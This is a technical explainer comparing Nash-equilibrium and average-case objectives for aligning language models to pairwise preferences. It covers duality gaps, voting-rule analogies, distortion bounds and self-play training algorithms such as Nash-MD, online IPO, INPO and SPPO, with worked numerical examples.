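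Suppose a second policy, π°, also satisfied the fixed-point equation. Then π* would score 1/2 + τ · KL(π° ‖ π*) against π°, and π° would score 1/2 + τ · KL(π* ‖ π°) against π*. These payoffs must sum to one, so both divergences are zero and the two policies are identical.

The players can't use different policies at equilibrium either. In a constant-sum game, any equilibrium policy for one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium policy for the other. Because the players here have the same options and payoffs, each player's equilibrium policy would also form an equilibrium with a copy of itself, and only one policy does that.

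### How much of the 50% guarantee survives

The regularised equilibrium guarantees a payoff of at least one half, but part of that payoff can come from the opponent's penalty. Moving the penalties to the other side of the last equation gives the raw win rate:

P(π* beats π) = 1/2 + τ · [KL(π ‖ π*) + KL(π* ‖ π_ref) − KL(π ‖ π_ref)].

Only the last term can lower the win rate below one half, and only if the opponent is further from the reference policy than π* is. Against every other opponent, π* is still guaranteed to win at least half the time. In particular, π* beats the reference policy more than half the time unless the two are identical.

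In the blue-sky example, an opponent that always gives the long answer has a KL divergence of 1.39 from the reference policy, compared with 0.47 for π*. π* wins only 44% of comparisons against this opponent, but its regularised payoff is still 0.53 because the opponent's KL penalty is larger.

Zhang and colleagues note that the regularised Nash policy wins at least half the time if the KL terms are negligible. Because this guarantee is otherwise lost, *COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2024) returns to the game without KL penalties, which its algorithm is designed to solve.

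The equation shows how small the penalty must be for the difference not to matter. Against any opponent π, π* wins at least 1/2 − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref) of comparisons. If the opponent always gives response y, the KL term is log(1 / π_ref(y)). So if the reference policy gives y 1% of the time and τ = 0.01, π* wins at least 45.4% of comparisons with that opponent.

Long answers are different, because any exact wording is extremely improbable. If an answer has 200 tokens (words or pieces of words), each with a one in two chance of being chosen, its log(1 / π_ref(y)) is about 139. Even at τ = 0.01, the limit on the shortfall is then 1.39, which is too high to rule anything out. The regularised Nash policy might still do well against that answer, but the equilibrium doesn't guarantee it.

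### The duality gap

The duality gap measures how far a policy is from equilibrium. Zhang and colleagues define it as

the maximum over π₁ of P_τ(π₁ beats π), minus the minimum over π₂ of P_τ(π beats π₂).

The first term is the best payoff any opponent can get against π, and the second is the worst payoff π can receive. Both equal one half at the equilibrium, so the gap there is zero. Every other policy in the regularised game has a positive gap.

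Without the penalty, the two terms add up to one, so the gap is 1 minus twice the policy's worst win rate. The blue-sky reference policy has its worst win rate, 35%, against the opponent that always gives the long answer. That opponent wins the other 65%, so the gap is 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30. A policy with a gap of 0.10 wins at least 45% of the time against every opponent.

The gap depends on which game we measure it in:

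| policy | gives the long answer | worst raw win rate | gap without penalty | gap at τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reference policy | 25% | 35% | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| regularised Nash policy | 71% | 44% | 0.12 | 0 |
| always the long answer | 100% | 50% | 0 | 0.07 |

A proof that training closes the gap in the regularised game therefore doesn't show that the resulting policy is unbeatable in raw comparisons.

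The gap is also hard to measure for a real language model, because both terms require a search over every possible opponent. Testing against known baselines gives only a lower limit on the gap. If a model wins 40% of its comparisons with some baseline, its gap without the penalty is at least 0.20. Even if it beats ten baselines, its gap could be large, because an untested opponent might beat it by a wide margin.

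### What the guarantee covers

A small duality gap certifies that a policy is hard to beat according to one preference function. Cai and colleagues are generous in calling this a formal certificate of approximate alignment, because if the comparisons come from a learned judge, the guarantee covers only that judge's preferences.

Swamy and colleagues mention that if two populations have the same Nash policy, it remains a Nash policy when their data are pooled. Its win rate against any opponent is at least one half in each population, so the weighted average of the two, which is its win rate in the pooled data, is also at least one half.

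The guarantee also holds only on average over a particular distribution of prompts. The argument that it holds on every prompt assumed that a policy can change its answer to one prompt without affecting its answers to the rest. A neural network uses the same parameters for all prompts, so training may improve some answers at the expense of others. The guarantee does not cover prompts outside the distribution.

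The guarantee only covers opponents in the allowed policy class. Zhang and colleagues consider policies that can produce exactly the same set of responses as the reference policy, and Liu and colleagues consider policies that produce only responses the starting model could. Neither guarantee covers an opponent that gives answers the starting model never would.

An example from Munos and colleagues shows that an equilibrium within a restricted class of policies can lose badly to a policy outside it. There are three responses, and every allowed policy must give the first exactly twice as often as the second. Always giving the third response is allowed, and it is an equilibrium because it wins at least half the time against every allowed policy. The second response beats the third 82% of the time, but always giving the second isn't allowed, so this weakness doesn't count against the equilibrium.

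Even within its scope, the guarantee is for a win rate of only one half, and the objective gives no credit for a higher win rate against a weak opponent. Without a penalty, the average-case solution has by definition the highest possible win rate against μ, which a Nash policy can match but not exceed.

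## When do the two objectives choose different policies?

The two objectives can lead to different policies only when there are at least three possible responses. In the first two examples below, the reference policy is also the fixed opponent.

### A cycle

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. The reference policy gives A 20% of the time, B 60% and C 20%. The win rates against it are:

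- A: 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 58%
- B: 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 50%
- C: 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 42%

Without a penalty, average-case training therefore produces a policy that always gives A. This policy wins only 30% of the time against an opponent that always gives C. The Nash policy is again an equal mixture, which wins half its comparisons against any opponent, including the reference policy. Compared with the Nash policy, the average-case policy's win rate is 8 percentage points higher against the reference policy and 20 points lower in the worst case.

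A is the best response only because the reference policy gives B so often. If the reference policy gave A 60% of the time instead, the best response would be C, and if it gave all three equally often, every policy would have a win rate of 50%. The Nash policy would be the same in all these cases, because the game without a penalty doesn't involve the reference policy.

A KL penalty brings the two solutions much closer together:

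| policy | A | B | C | win rate against reference | worst win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| reference | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 50% | 42% |
| average-case, no penalty | 1 | 0 | 0 | 58% | 30% |
| Nash, no penalty | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 50% | 50% |
| average-case, τ = 0.1 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.08 | 52.5% | 41% |
| regularised Nash, τ = 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 51.5% | 45% |

We can check the policy in the last row with the fixed-point equation. Against that policy, A wins 55.3% of the time, B 46.3% and C 48.4%. Multiplying the reference probabilities by exp(5.53), exp(4.63) and exp(4.84) and rescaling the results to add up to one gives the same policy.

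The two penalised policies differ mainly in how often they produce C. Average-case training cuts C from 20% to 8% because C usually loses to B, the reference policy's most common answer. The regularised Nash policy keeps C at 18% because C beats A, which has become common. Each policy wins almost exactly half of its comparisons with the other, so a direct comparison wouldn't show that one is easier to exploit.

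### A disagreement without a cycle

The objectives can disagree much more sharply when there is no cycle. Suppose A beats both B and C 51% of the time, and B beats C 90% of the time. The reference policy gives C 80% of the time and A and B 10% each. These win rates could arise if 51% of people rank A first, 49% rank it last, and 90% prefer B to C.

Against the reference policy, B wins 0.1 × 0.49 + 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 81.9% of the time, and A wins 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.51 + 0.8 × 0.51 = 50.9%, so average-case training chooses B. The Nash policy always gives A, the Condorcet winner.

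B's worst opponent is A, and B still wins 49% of those comparisons. Choosing A, the Nash policy, raises the worst-case win rate by only one point and lowers the win rate against the reference policy by 31 points. If people currently use the reference policy, replacing it with A gives nearly half of them their least favourite answer, whereas most of them would consider B an improvement.

The penalty matters here too:

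| τ | average-case: A, B, C | regularised Nash: A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4%, 79%, 17% | 25%, 53%, 21% |
| 0.01 | 0%, 100%, 0% | 73%, 27%, 0% |
| no penalty | 0%, 100%, 0% | 100%, 0%, 0% |

At τ = 0.1, even the regularised Nash policy gives B most often. It still gives C about a fifth of the time, and B beats C so much more often than A does that B has the higher win rate against the policy as a whole. A overtakes B only when the penalty is small enough for C to disappear from the policy.

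At τ = 0.1, the average-case policy also has the better worst-case win rate, 43% compared with 42% for the regularised Nash policy. Both do worst against an opponent that always gives B. The regularised Nash policy can have the lower worst-case win rate because it maximises the worst penalised payoff, not the worst win rate. The average-case policy has also moved further from the reference policy, with a KL divergence of 1.34 compared with 0.85. Two methods trained with the same τ can therefore end up at different distances from the reference policy, and an experimenter who matches only τ can mistake the effect of distance for an effect of the objective.

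### When the objectives agree

Without a penalty, the two objectives agree if one response does at least as well as every other response against each possible opponent. That response has the highest average win rate against any mixture of opponents. It also wins at least half the time against every response, because any response wins half the time against itself and this one does at least as well against it. Always giving this response is therefore a Nash policy.

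Under the Bradley-Terry model, the response with the highest score is always the most likely to beat any given opponent. This is why Zhang and Ranganath found that the choice of opponent doesn't matter under this model. If several responses tie for the highest score, both objectives allow any mixture of them.

The two objectives can choose different policies even when the preferences contain no cycles. In the last example, A beats B, but B does much better than A against C. Bradley-Terry doesn't allow this, because a response with a higher score must do better against every opponent.

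With a penalty, the policies can differ even under Bradley-Terry. Suppose A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time. Under Bradley-Terry the odds multiply, so A beats C 90% of the time. The reference policy again gives C 80% of the time. At τ = 0.1, the average-case policy gives A 76% of the time, B 14% and C 10%. The regularised Nash policy gives A 81%, B 7% and C 11%.

A scores higher than B under both objectives, but the size of the gap differs. Against C, A wins 90% of the time and B wins 75%, a gap of 15 points. Against A or B, the gap is 25 points. The reference policy mostly gives C, so the average gap against it is 17 points. The regularised Nash policy mostly gives A, so the average gap against it is 24 points. When the opponent is weak, the win rates of a good answer and a very good one are closer, so the penalty leaves more probability on the good one.

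### Two voting rules

Average-case training is a version of the Borda rule that weights each opposing response by how often the opponent μ gives it. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) point out in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that IPO, DPO and RLHF all choose the same response when there is no penalty and the comparison data are drawn from μ. Worst-case training without a penalty gives a maximal lottery.

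*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) uses five people's rankings of three colours to show how the maximal lottery and the Borda rule can differ. Two people rank the colours red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. Blue beats each of the other colours by three votes to two, so the maximal lottery always chooses blue. The Borda rule gives two points for a first place and one for a second, so red wins with 7 points, ahead of blue with 6 and green with 2.

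Green is nobody's favourite, but without it blue would win under both rules. In average-case training, the best response depends on how often the opponent gives green. Everyone prefers red to green, while only 60% prefer blue to green, so an opponent that often gives green favours red. From the win rates, red is the best response if the opponent gives green more than 20% of the time, and blue is the best if it gives green less often.

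Maura-Rivero and colleagues consider this a failure of RLHF, because adding an option that can't win shouldn't change the winner. A defender of the Borda rule can reply that green is relevant, because the two people who rank blue below green may dislike blue strongly, and a direct vote between red and blue doesn't show this. But the Borda rule doesn't really measure strength of feeling either. It counts the options that people rank between red and blue, and here that number depends on what the opponent happens to produce.

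Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the two rules by simulating 2,048 comparisons from each of several populations and fine-tuning Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, to name a favourite colour. They trained one copy with ordinary RLHF and another with the self-play method of Swamy and colleagues. In the five-person example, the RLHF model almost always answered red and the self-play model almost always answered blue. When the options were only red and blue, both models chose blue. For a population with cyclic preferences, the RLHF model chose one arbitrary colour, while the self-play model gave each colour about a third of the time. The experiment confirms that the algorithms follow their voting rules, but it doesn't show how often real preferences lead to such conflicts, because it used simulated voters and only three possible answers.

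Duplicates create a related problem for the Borda rule. Halpern and colleagues explain that language models often produce many paraphrases of the same answer, and adding paraphrases can change the winner if each counts as a separate candidate. Exact duplicates don't affect a maximal lottery in this way, but near-duplicates can still shift probability. Suppose we add to the cycle a copy of A with slightly better punctuation, which beats A 50.1% of the time and does as well as A against B and C. The copy takes over A's entire third. Users would hardly notice, because they would still get essentially the same answer a third of the time, but a developer tracking the probability of each exact wording would see a large change.

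### Staying inside the Smith set

A Condorcet winner doesn't always exist, so voting theorists also use a more general concept, the Smith set. This is the smallest non-empty group of responses in which every member beats every response outside the group. If there is a Condorcet winner, the Smith set contains only that response. If three responses form a cycle, it contains all three, and a fourth response that loses to each of them is left out.

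A method is Smith consistent if it gives only responses from the Smith set. The unpenalised Nash policy is Smith consistent when there are no ties. Average-case training isn't, since it chose B in the example where the Smith set contained only A.

*Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* shows which other payoffs would preserve this property. For a continuous payoff Ψ(P(y beats y')), the game is Smith consistent exactly when Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2) for every t and Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for every t below 1/2. The equation means that one player's gain is an equal loss for the other. The plain win rate satisfies both conditions, and so do log-odds, at least for probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. Using log-odds in the two-player game would therefore keep the guarantee while applying the same transformation as RLHF. The squared win rate violates the equation, because the payoffs for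 a certain win and a certain loss add up to 1, while those for two even contests add up to 0.5.

So Smith consistency doesn't require the plain win rate. The paper interprets this as a kind of robustness, because an imperfect preference model can still lead to the right Condorcet winner as long as it gets the majority right for each pair. But the Nash choice can then depend entirely on which side of 50% a close comparison falls. In the example without a cycle, if A's true win rate against B and against C were 49% instead of 51%, the Nash policy would switch from always giving A to always giving B, while the average-case choice would stay the same.

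Halpern and colleagues say the Borda rule favours broad acceptability, since it tends to choose a compromise that no group strongly objects to. The usual criticism is that it favours bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. Whether A's narrow majority should beat B's broad appeal depends on what people are owed. Smith consistency requires siding with the majority, but it doesn't establish that this is what people are owed.

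Zhang and Ranganath see no obvious reason to consider only the game that uses the plain win rate, because serving people's preferences isn't inherently zero-sum.

### Which objective gives people more of what they want?

Gölz and colleagues compare the methods by their average benefit to users. They assume that each user assigns every response y a utility u(y) between 0 and 1, and compares responses using a personal Bradley-Terry model in which the score of y is β · u(y). β determines how reliably users choose the response they value more. Users' utilities can differ completely, so the preferences of the whole population needn't follow Bradley-Terry and can even contain cycles.

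A method's distortion is the highest average utility that any allowed policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces, for the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 2 means that the method always achieves at least half of the highest possible average utility.

Without further information, some distortion is unavoidable. Suppose 18.7% of users value one special response at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 81.3% value the special response at 0 and everything else at 0.1. If β = 4.6, the small group picks the special response about 99% of the time, while the large group picks the other response only 61% of the time. The special response therefore wins 50% of its comparisons with any other response, even though its average utility is 0.187, compared with 0.081 for the others. If each user provides only one comparison, no training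 method can tell which response is special.

Making this construction as bad as possible gives a lower limit on distortion for every method that gets one comparison per user:

(β / 2) · (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β)).

At β = 4.6, this is 2.34. Gölz and colleagues prove that the Nash policy never does worse than this limit. Write U(π) for the average utility of a policy. The proof uses an inequality that holds for any population and, at β = 4.6, reads

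P(π beats π') − 0.5 ≤ 1.15 · U(π) − 0.49 · U(π').

Let π be the Nash policy and π' the policy with the highest average utility. The Nash policy wins at least half the time, so the left side is at least zero. U(π) is therefore at least 0.49/1.15, or 43%, of U(π'), which corresponds to a distortion of 2.34.

The proof shows why the worst-case guarantee is useful even when nobody expects a hostile opponent. Developers don't know which policy would give users the highest average utility, but a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against every opponent will also do so against that policy.

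With a KL penalty, the guarantee applies only relative to policies that are no further from the reference policy than the regularised Nash policy is. As the previous section showed, the regularised Nash policy wins at least half the time against each of these policies. By the same inequality, its average utility is therefore at least 43% of the highest among them.

We know only that the average-case winner does at least as well against μ as the best response does, not how the two compare directly. The proof for the Borda rule therefore applies the inequality twice, which squares the factor. At β = 4.6, this raises the upper bound on distortion without a penalty from 2.34 to about 5.5. The true worst case may be below this bound, but for large β it is at least about twice that of the Nash policy.

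### A strong opponent can mislead average-case training

The gap can become much larger when the opponent produces answers that the trained policy can't. Suppose the opponent almost always gives an excellent answer, Z, that the reference policy almost never produces. Under a tight KL limit, the trained policy effectively has to choose between two weaker answers, X and Y. Let β = 4.6 again, with these invented utilities:

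| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% of users | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| 4% of users | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| average utility | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.96 |

X and Y both almost always lose to Z, but Y wins 4.9% of the time and X wins 4.4%, because nearly all of the small group prefers Y. Training to beat Z therefore favours Y, although X has nearly five times Y's average utility. X beats Y in 69% of direct comparisons, so the Nash policy, whose opponents are under the same KL limit, chooses X.

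These numbers come from adapting a construction that Gölz and colleagues use against RLHF. They prove that RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β when policies must stay near the reference policy. It can also be unbounded for a fixed β if the two responses in each pair aren't drawn independently. The Nash policy's distortion keeps the same bound in both cases, given enough data on every pair.

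The construction relies on a large mismatch between the opponent and the reference policy. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the comparison data come from the reference policy itself. The exponential result is therefore a reason to be careful about training a weak model to beat a much stronger one, since the few comparisons that the weak model wins may come from an unusual group of users. It does not give a developer who uses the reference policy as the opponent a reason to abandon average-case training.

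These results all concern the worst possible population, and two methods with different worst cases can perform equally well on real populations. They also assume that utilities lie on a common scale from 0 to 1 and that β is the same for everyone. The 43% guarantee is respectable for such a general result, but a developer who could measure utilities directly would have no reason to settle for it.

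### Majorities, minorities and multiple answers

A policy can have high average utility and still serve many people badly. One proposed remedy is preference matching, which requires the policy to give responses in proportion to their support. If 70% of people prefer one of two responses, the policy should give that response 70% of the time. The unpenalised Nash and average-case policies both always give that response.

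Changing the payoff doesn't solve this. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* proves that, in games without a KL penalty, no smooth payoff that can be learned from pairwise preferences guarantees a unique equilibrium matching the target, even when the Bradley-Terry model holds. Randomising in a cycle is therefore a weaker form of diversity than matching the population. Ordinary RLHF, which includes this penalty, can match preferences under Bradley-Terry if the reference policy is uniform and τ = 1, because each response's probability is then proportional to exp(r(y)).

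The lack of diversity also matters when users can choose among several answers. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (Cai and Zheng, 2026) studies a model that produces k responses and lets the user pick a favourite. If 51% of people prefer A and 49% prefer B, the Nash policy produces k copies of A, and the extra copies don't help anyone. With five responses, a policy that gives A and B equally often would include both about 94% of the time, so nearly everyone could have their favourite.

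Cai and Zheng replace the two-player game with a game for k + 1 players. Each player submits one response, and a user picks the best. If all the players use the same policy, each wins with probability 1/(k + 1). At equilibrium, no player can do better by switching to another policy, so the other k responses together win at least k/(k + 1) of the time against any single response. That is 2/3 for two responses and 90% for nine, and no method can guarantee more in general. The ordinary Nash policy is optimal for showing one answer, but for some populations, no number of samples from it raises the guarantee noticeably above 50%.

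If the system knows something about its users, it can also give different people different answers. In the example without a cycle, it could give A to the 51% who rank it first and B or C to everyone else. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, point out that the distortion guarantee for the Nash policy covers only the population as a whole, so some groups can do much worse. If the groups didn't overlap, developers could solve one game per group. But people usually belong to several groups, and 20 overlapping groups can produce about a million combinations, most of them with very little data.

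The GLHF method trains one policy that takes a user's groups into account. It ensures that, within every group, no fixed policy is much preferred to the trained one on average. The amount of data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. The distortion bound that the Nash policy has for the whole population then holds within each group. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite response and the policy can always give it within the KL limit, the group's distortion approaches 1. If group membership is unrelated to preferences, the worst-case bound can't improve.

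Brodkey and colleagues tested this using people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person for training and measured the results with held-out ratings. For the worst-served group, distortion averaged 1.28 with the Nash policy and 1.08 with GLHF. The best single policy for that group would therefore have given its members 28% more utility than the Nash policy and 8% more than GLHF. The Nash policy was far better for that group than its theoretical worst case, although choosing among four coffees is much simpler than choosing among all possible answers to a prompt.

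## How is the worst-case game trained with one model?

Algorithms for the worst-case game solve a series of average-case problems. In each round, they take the current policy, π_t, as the opponent and look for the policy π that maximises

P(π beats π_t) − (1/η) · KL(π ‖ π_t).

This is the average-case objective with the current policy doing two jobs, as the opponent and as the anchor. The number η is a step size. Its inverse replaces τ, so a larger η lets the policy move further in one round. The best policy has the same kind of formula as before:

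π_{t+1}(y) = π_t(y) · exp(η · P(y beats π_t)) / Z.

The new policy then becomes the opponent for the next round. Training a policy against its current or past versions is called self-play, and learning theorists call this particular update Hedge or multiplicative weights.

In the earlier cycle with 70% win rates, training starts from the reference policy (A 20%, B 60%, C 20%). At η = 10, the first round gives the average-case solution at τ = 0.1, with A at 39%, B at 53% and C at 8%, and average-case training would stop there. In self-play, the second round uses this policy as the opponent and moves to A 73.8%, B 21.6% and C 4.6%. C now has the highest win rate, 60%, because it beats A, so the third round makes C more common again.

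*Direct Nash Optimization* (Rosset, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) points out that solving a round exactly produces a policy that beats the previous one. Keeping π_t would give a payoff of 1/2, so the best policy must have a payoff of at least 1/2 after the KL penalty is subtracted. Its win rate against π_t is therefore at least 1/2 + (1/η) · KL(π_{t+1} ‖ π_t). In the example, the first new policy beats the starting policy 52.5% of the time, and the second beats the first 55% of the time.

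But a new policy can beat the previous one and still be easier for other opponents to beat. Over the same two rounds, the policy's win rate against the best possible opponent falls from 42% to 41% and then to 40%. Whether the rounds approach an equilibrium depends on the step size, the penalty and which policy the developer keeps at the end.

### Why one model is enough

Swamy and colleagues prove that training one model is enough to solve the worst-case game, even though the game has two players. The more obvious approach, training two models against each other, requires keeping both in memory, and such adversarial training is known to be unstable.

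Suppose two copies of the same learning algorithm play each other, starting from the same policy. The rules treat both players alike, so both copies face the same problem and make the same update. Their policies therefore stay identical after every round, so we only need to train one.

We can also see why one learner is enough to find a Nash policy. The learner always plays itself, so its win rate is 1/2 in every round. Let R be its regret after T rounds, meaning the extra wins that the best fixed policy would have collected against the same opponents. Then no fixed policy can average a win rate above 1/2 + R/T against the T policies the learner has used.

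A mixture of those T policies picks one at random for each response. An opponent's win rate against the mixture is its average win rate against the T policies, so no opponent beats the mixture more than 1/2 + R/T of the time. For no-regret algorithms, which include Hedge with a suitable step size, R/T shrinks to zero as T grows. The guarantee covers the mixture and may not hold for the final policy.

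### SPO: the win rate as a reward

Swamy and colleagues call their algorithm self-play preference optimisation (SPO). The policy produces several responses to a prompt, and a preference model or a person compares every pair, which takes ten comparisons for five responses. Each response's reward is based on the share of its comparisons that it wins. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then makes the highly rewarded responses more likely.

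The reward changes with the policy. In the cycle, A earns a high reward while the policy mostly gives B, but a low reward once C is common. Ordinary RLHF can approximate this if developers keep refitting the reward model to fresh comparisons from the current policy. By the Borda result, such a model ranks responses by their win rate against that policy, at least if it can give each response a separate score. Swamy and colleagues therefore suggest that frequently updated versions of RLHF and DPO may find the Nash policy on average.

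The SPO experiments used small choice problems and simulated control tasks, and left language models to later work. In one test, three populations each had consistent preferences over three options, but their combined preferences formed a cycle. SPO came very close to the Nash policy, while training with a reward model typically led to a single option. In another test, a simulated walking robot had to choose a direction, and each direction lost to those just ahead of it on the circle. The robot's chosen direction kept moving around the circle during training, so the robot matched the balanced solution only on average.

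Dropping the reward model can hurt performance when comparisons are noisy, because a fitted reward model averages out some of the errors. When Swamy and colleagues reversed some preferences at random, SPO matched the reward-model method on some tasks and did noticeably worse on others.

### Nash-MD: an opponent pulled towards the reference policy

In the updates so far, the reference policy is only a possible starting point. To solve the game with a KL penalty, each round must also pull the policy back towards π_ref. Standard mirror descent, a general method for taking regularised steps, does this by changing the anchor from π_t to

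m_t(y) = π_t(y)^(1−ητ) · π_ref(y)^(ητ) / Z.

This is a geometric mixture, which averages the log-probabilities of the two policies. Suppose the current policy produces A nine times as often as B, and the reference policy produces them equally often. A half-and-half geometric mixture produces A three times as often as B, or 75% of the time. Choosing one of the two policies at random would produce A 70% of the time.

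The update becomes

π_{t+1}(y) = m_t(y) · exp(η · P(y beats π_t)) / Z.

If the policy stops changing, we can replace both π_t and π_{t+1} with π*, and the update reduces to the fixed-point condition for the regularised Nash policy.

Nash-MD, the algorithm from Munos and colleagues, also uses the mixture as the opponent, so the exponent contains P(y beats m_t) instead of P(y beats π_t). This opponent is a version of the current policy that is closer to the reference policy, and developers don't have to store past policies to produce it.

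When ητ = 1, the mixture is the reference policy, so Nash-MD reaches the average-case solution against π_ref in one round and stays there. Mirror descent instead moves to the best reply to π_t in every round, which is the unstable search that Zhang and colleagues warn about. Using a smaller step size avoids both outcomes.

A language model has far too many possible responses to apply the formula directly, so Munos and colleagues use a policy gradient. They draw y from the current policy π and y' from the opponent, ask the preference model to compare them, and move the model's parameters in the direction

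(P(y beats y') − 1/2 − τ · log(π(y) / π_ref(y))) · ∇log π(y).

Here ∇log π(y) is the direction that most quickly increases the probability of y. The update makes y more likely if it wins more than half the time and isn't already too much more likely than under π_ref. Subtracting 1/2 doesn't change the average update, but it reduces the random variation between updates.

In this version, developers directly set β, the reference policy's share of the mixture. The opponent is the current policy at β = 0 and the reference policy at β = 1, where the method becomes ordinary average-case training. Munos and colleagues got their best results with β between 0.125 and 0.375.

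A constant β between 0 and 1 changes the solution as well as the path to it. The gradient is zero when the policy is the best reply to the mixture, which still differs from the policy itself. Practical Nash-MD therefore aims for a solution between the average-case policy and the regularised Nash policy. The theoretical algorithm avoids this by shrinking its steps, which also shrinks the reference policy's share of the mixture towards zero.

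Sampling from the mixture requires another approximation. A language model writes one token at a time, so Munos and colleagues mix the two policies' probabilities for each next token, which is not the same as mixing the probabilities of whole responses. Suppose both policies start with "yes" half the time and "no" half the time. After "yes" they continue identically. After "no" there are two possible continuations, to which one policy gives probabilities of 90% and 10% and the other 10% and 90%. Mixing token by token starts with "no" 50% of the time. An equal geometric mixture of whole responses starts with "no" only 37.5% of the time, because geometric mixing reduces the probability of responses on which the policies disagree. Munos and colleagues leave the effect of this difference to future work.

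### Is GRPO with group win rates the same step?

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method from DeepSeek, also samples a group of responses to each prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

If a response's reward is the share of comparisons it wins against the rest of its group, the average reward is exactly 1/2, because every comparison produces one win and one loss. Without the division, and with the same KL penalty as the game, an update on fresh samples is the policy gradient above at β = 0, which is the same step as self-play. The only difference is that it averages several comparisons where Munos and colleagues use one.

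When the centred win rates are divided by their standard deviation, 51% and 49% in a group of two become +1 and −1, and so do 99% and 1%. A near tie therefore moves the policy as much as a near-unanimous preference. With large groups, training can only converge to a regularised Nash policy whose KL coefficient is τ · s instead of τ, where s is the standard deviation of the win rates for that prompt. The penalty is then weakest on the prompts where the responses are most evenly matched.

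The same algorithm can optimise different objectives depending on where its reward comes from. GRPO, for example, is ordinary RLHF if a Bradley-Terry reward model supplies the scores, and average-case training if the reward is a win rate against a fixed model.

### Online IPO: the same loss on fresh data

*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* turns IPO into a self-play method by sampling both responses from the current policy and using a preference model to pick the winner. The loss and its anchor, π_ref, stay the same. When computing the gradient, the algorithm treats the sampled responses as fixed data.

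The IPO loss has its minimum at the average-case solution against whichever policy supplies the data. In online training, the policy being trained supplies the data, so training can converge only to a policy that satisfies the game's regularised Nash condition.

Each online IPO update also moves the policy in the same direction, on average, as a self-play update. If y beats y' with probability p, averaging over the two possible verdicts gives an online IPO gradient proportional to the margin of y over y' minus (p − 1/2)/τ. Averaging over y' as well leaves 4/τ times the policy gradient of Munos and colleagues at β = 0, with the sign reversed because training minimises a loss. Online IPO may get more information from each pair, because it changes the probabilities of both responses after each comparison, whereas the policy gradient uses y' only as a comparison for y.

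This equivalence depends on sampling new data from the current model often. Taking only a few gradient steps between samples approximates self-play. If developers instead sample a large batch from π_t and train until the loss reaches its minimum, they solve a complete average-case problem and get the best reply to π_t. Repeating this gives the unstable search again, so the number of gradient steps between samples is part of the algorithm.

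DPO still differs from IPO when both use online data. In the blue-sky example with two answers and τ = 0.1, online IPO gives the long answer 71% of the time, as the regularised Nash policy does, while online DPO gives it 99.9% of the time. The paper proves that for two responses, online DPO has the same solution as the regularised game only if the preference is an even split.

The paper also proposes IPO-MD, which keeps the IPO loss but samples both responses from a mixture of the current and reference policies, as Nash-MD does for its opponent.

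### INPO: two anchors in one loss

Iterative Nash policy optimisation (INPO), from Zhang and colleagues, applies the IPO idea to the mirror descent update. Its anchor is m_t, the mixture of the current and reference policies. Dividing the update for one response by the update for another cancels Z, and taking logarithms gives

log(π_{t+1}(y) / π_{t+1}(y')) − log(m_t(y) / m_t(y')) = η · (P(y beats π_t) − P(y' beats π_t)).

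This has the same form as the equation behind IPO, with η in place of 1/τ and m_t in place of π_ref. The same replacement of win rates by single verdicts therefore works. INPO samples pairs of responses from π_t, asks which one wins, and minimises

(margin of the winner over the loser, relative to m_t − η/2)².

For example, when η = 2 and τ = 0.1, the anchor is weighted 80% on the current policy and 20% on the reference policy, and the target margin is 1.

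Anchoring the policy to π_t keeps successive rounds stable, and anchoring it to π_ref discourages it from exploiting errors in the preference model. Setting ητ = 1 removes π_t from the anchor and reduces the loss to the IPO loss.

INPO needs only the probabilities that the two policies assign to responses already sampled from π_t, since the normalising constant of m_t cancels in the margin. It therefore never samples from the mixture, which avoids Nash-MD's token-by-token approximation. Zhang and colleagues also emphasise that INPO needs only one verdict per pair, not an estimate of each response's win rate. As with IPO, the proof requires the two responses to be sampled independently, here from π_t.

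### SPPO: a target for each response

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, use almost the same name as Swamy and colleagues for a separate method, which they abbreviate to SPPO. They begin with the unpenalised update and take its logarithm:

log(π_{t+1}(y) / π_t(y)) = η · P(y beats π_t) − log Z.

Online IPO and INPO remove Z by comparing two responses. SPPO keeps a separate equation for each response, replaces log Z with the constant η/2, and minimises

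(log(π(y) / π_t(y)) − η · (P(y beats π_t) − 1/2))².

The target is zero for a response that wins half the time, positive for one that wins more and negative for one that wins less. To estimate the win rates, Wu and colleagues sample K responses per prompt and compare them with one another using PairRM, a preference model with only 0.4 billion parameters. This takes up to K² queries per prompt.

The SPPO paper argues that separate targets for the winner and loser help keep the winner from becoming less likely along with the loser, as can happen with IPO and other pairwise losses. For a single pair with a certain winner, SPPO's targets are the winner's probability multiplied by exp(η/2) and the loser's multiplied by exp(−η/2). IPO's loss is minimised by any two changes that produce the right ratio.

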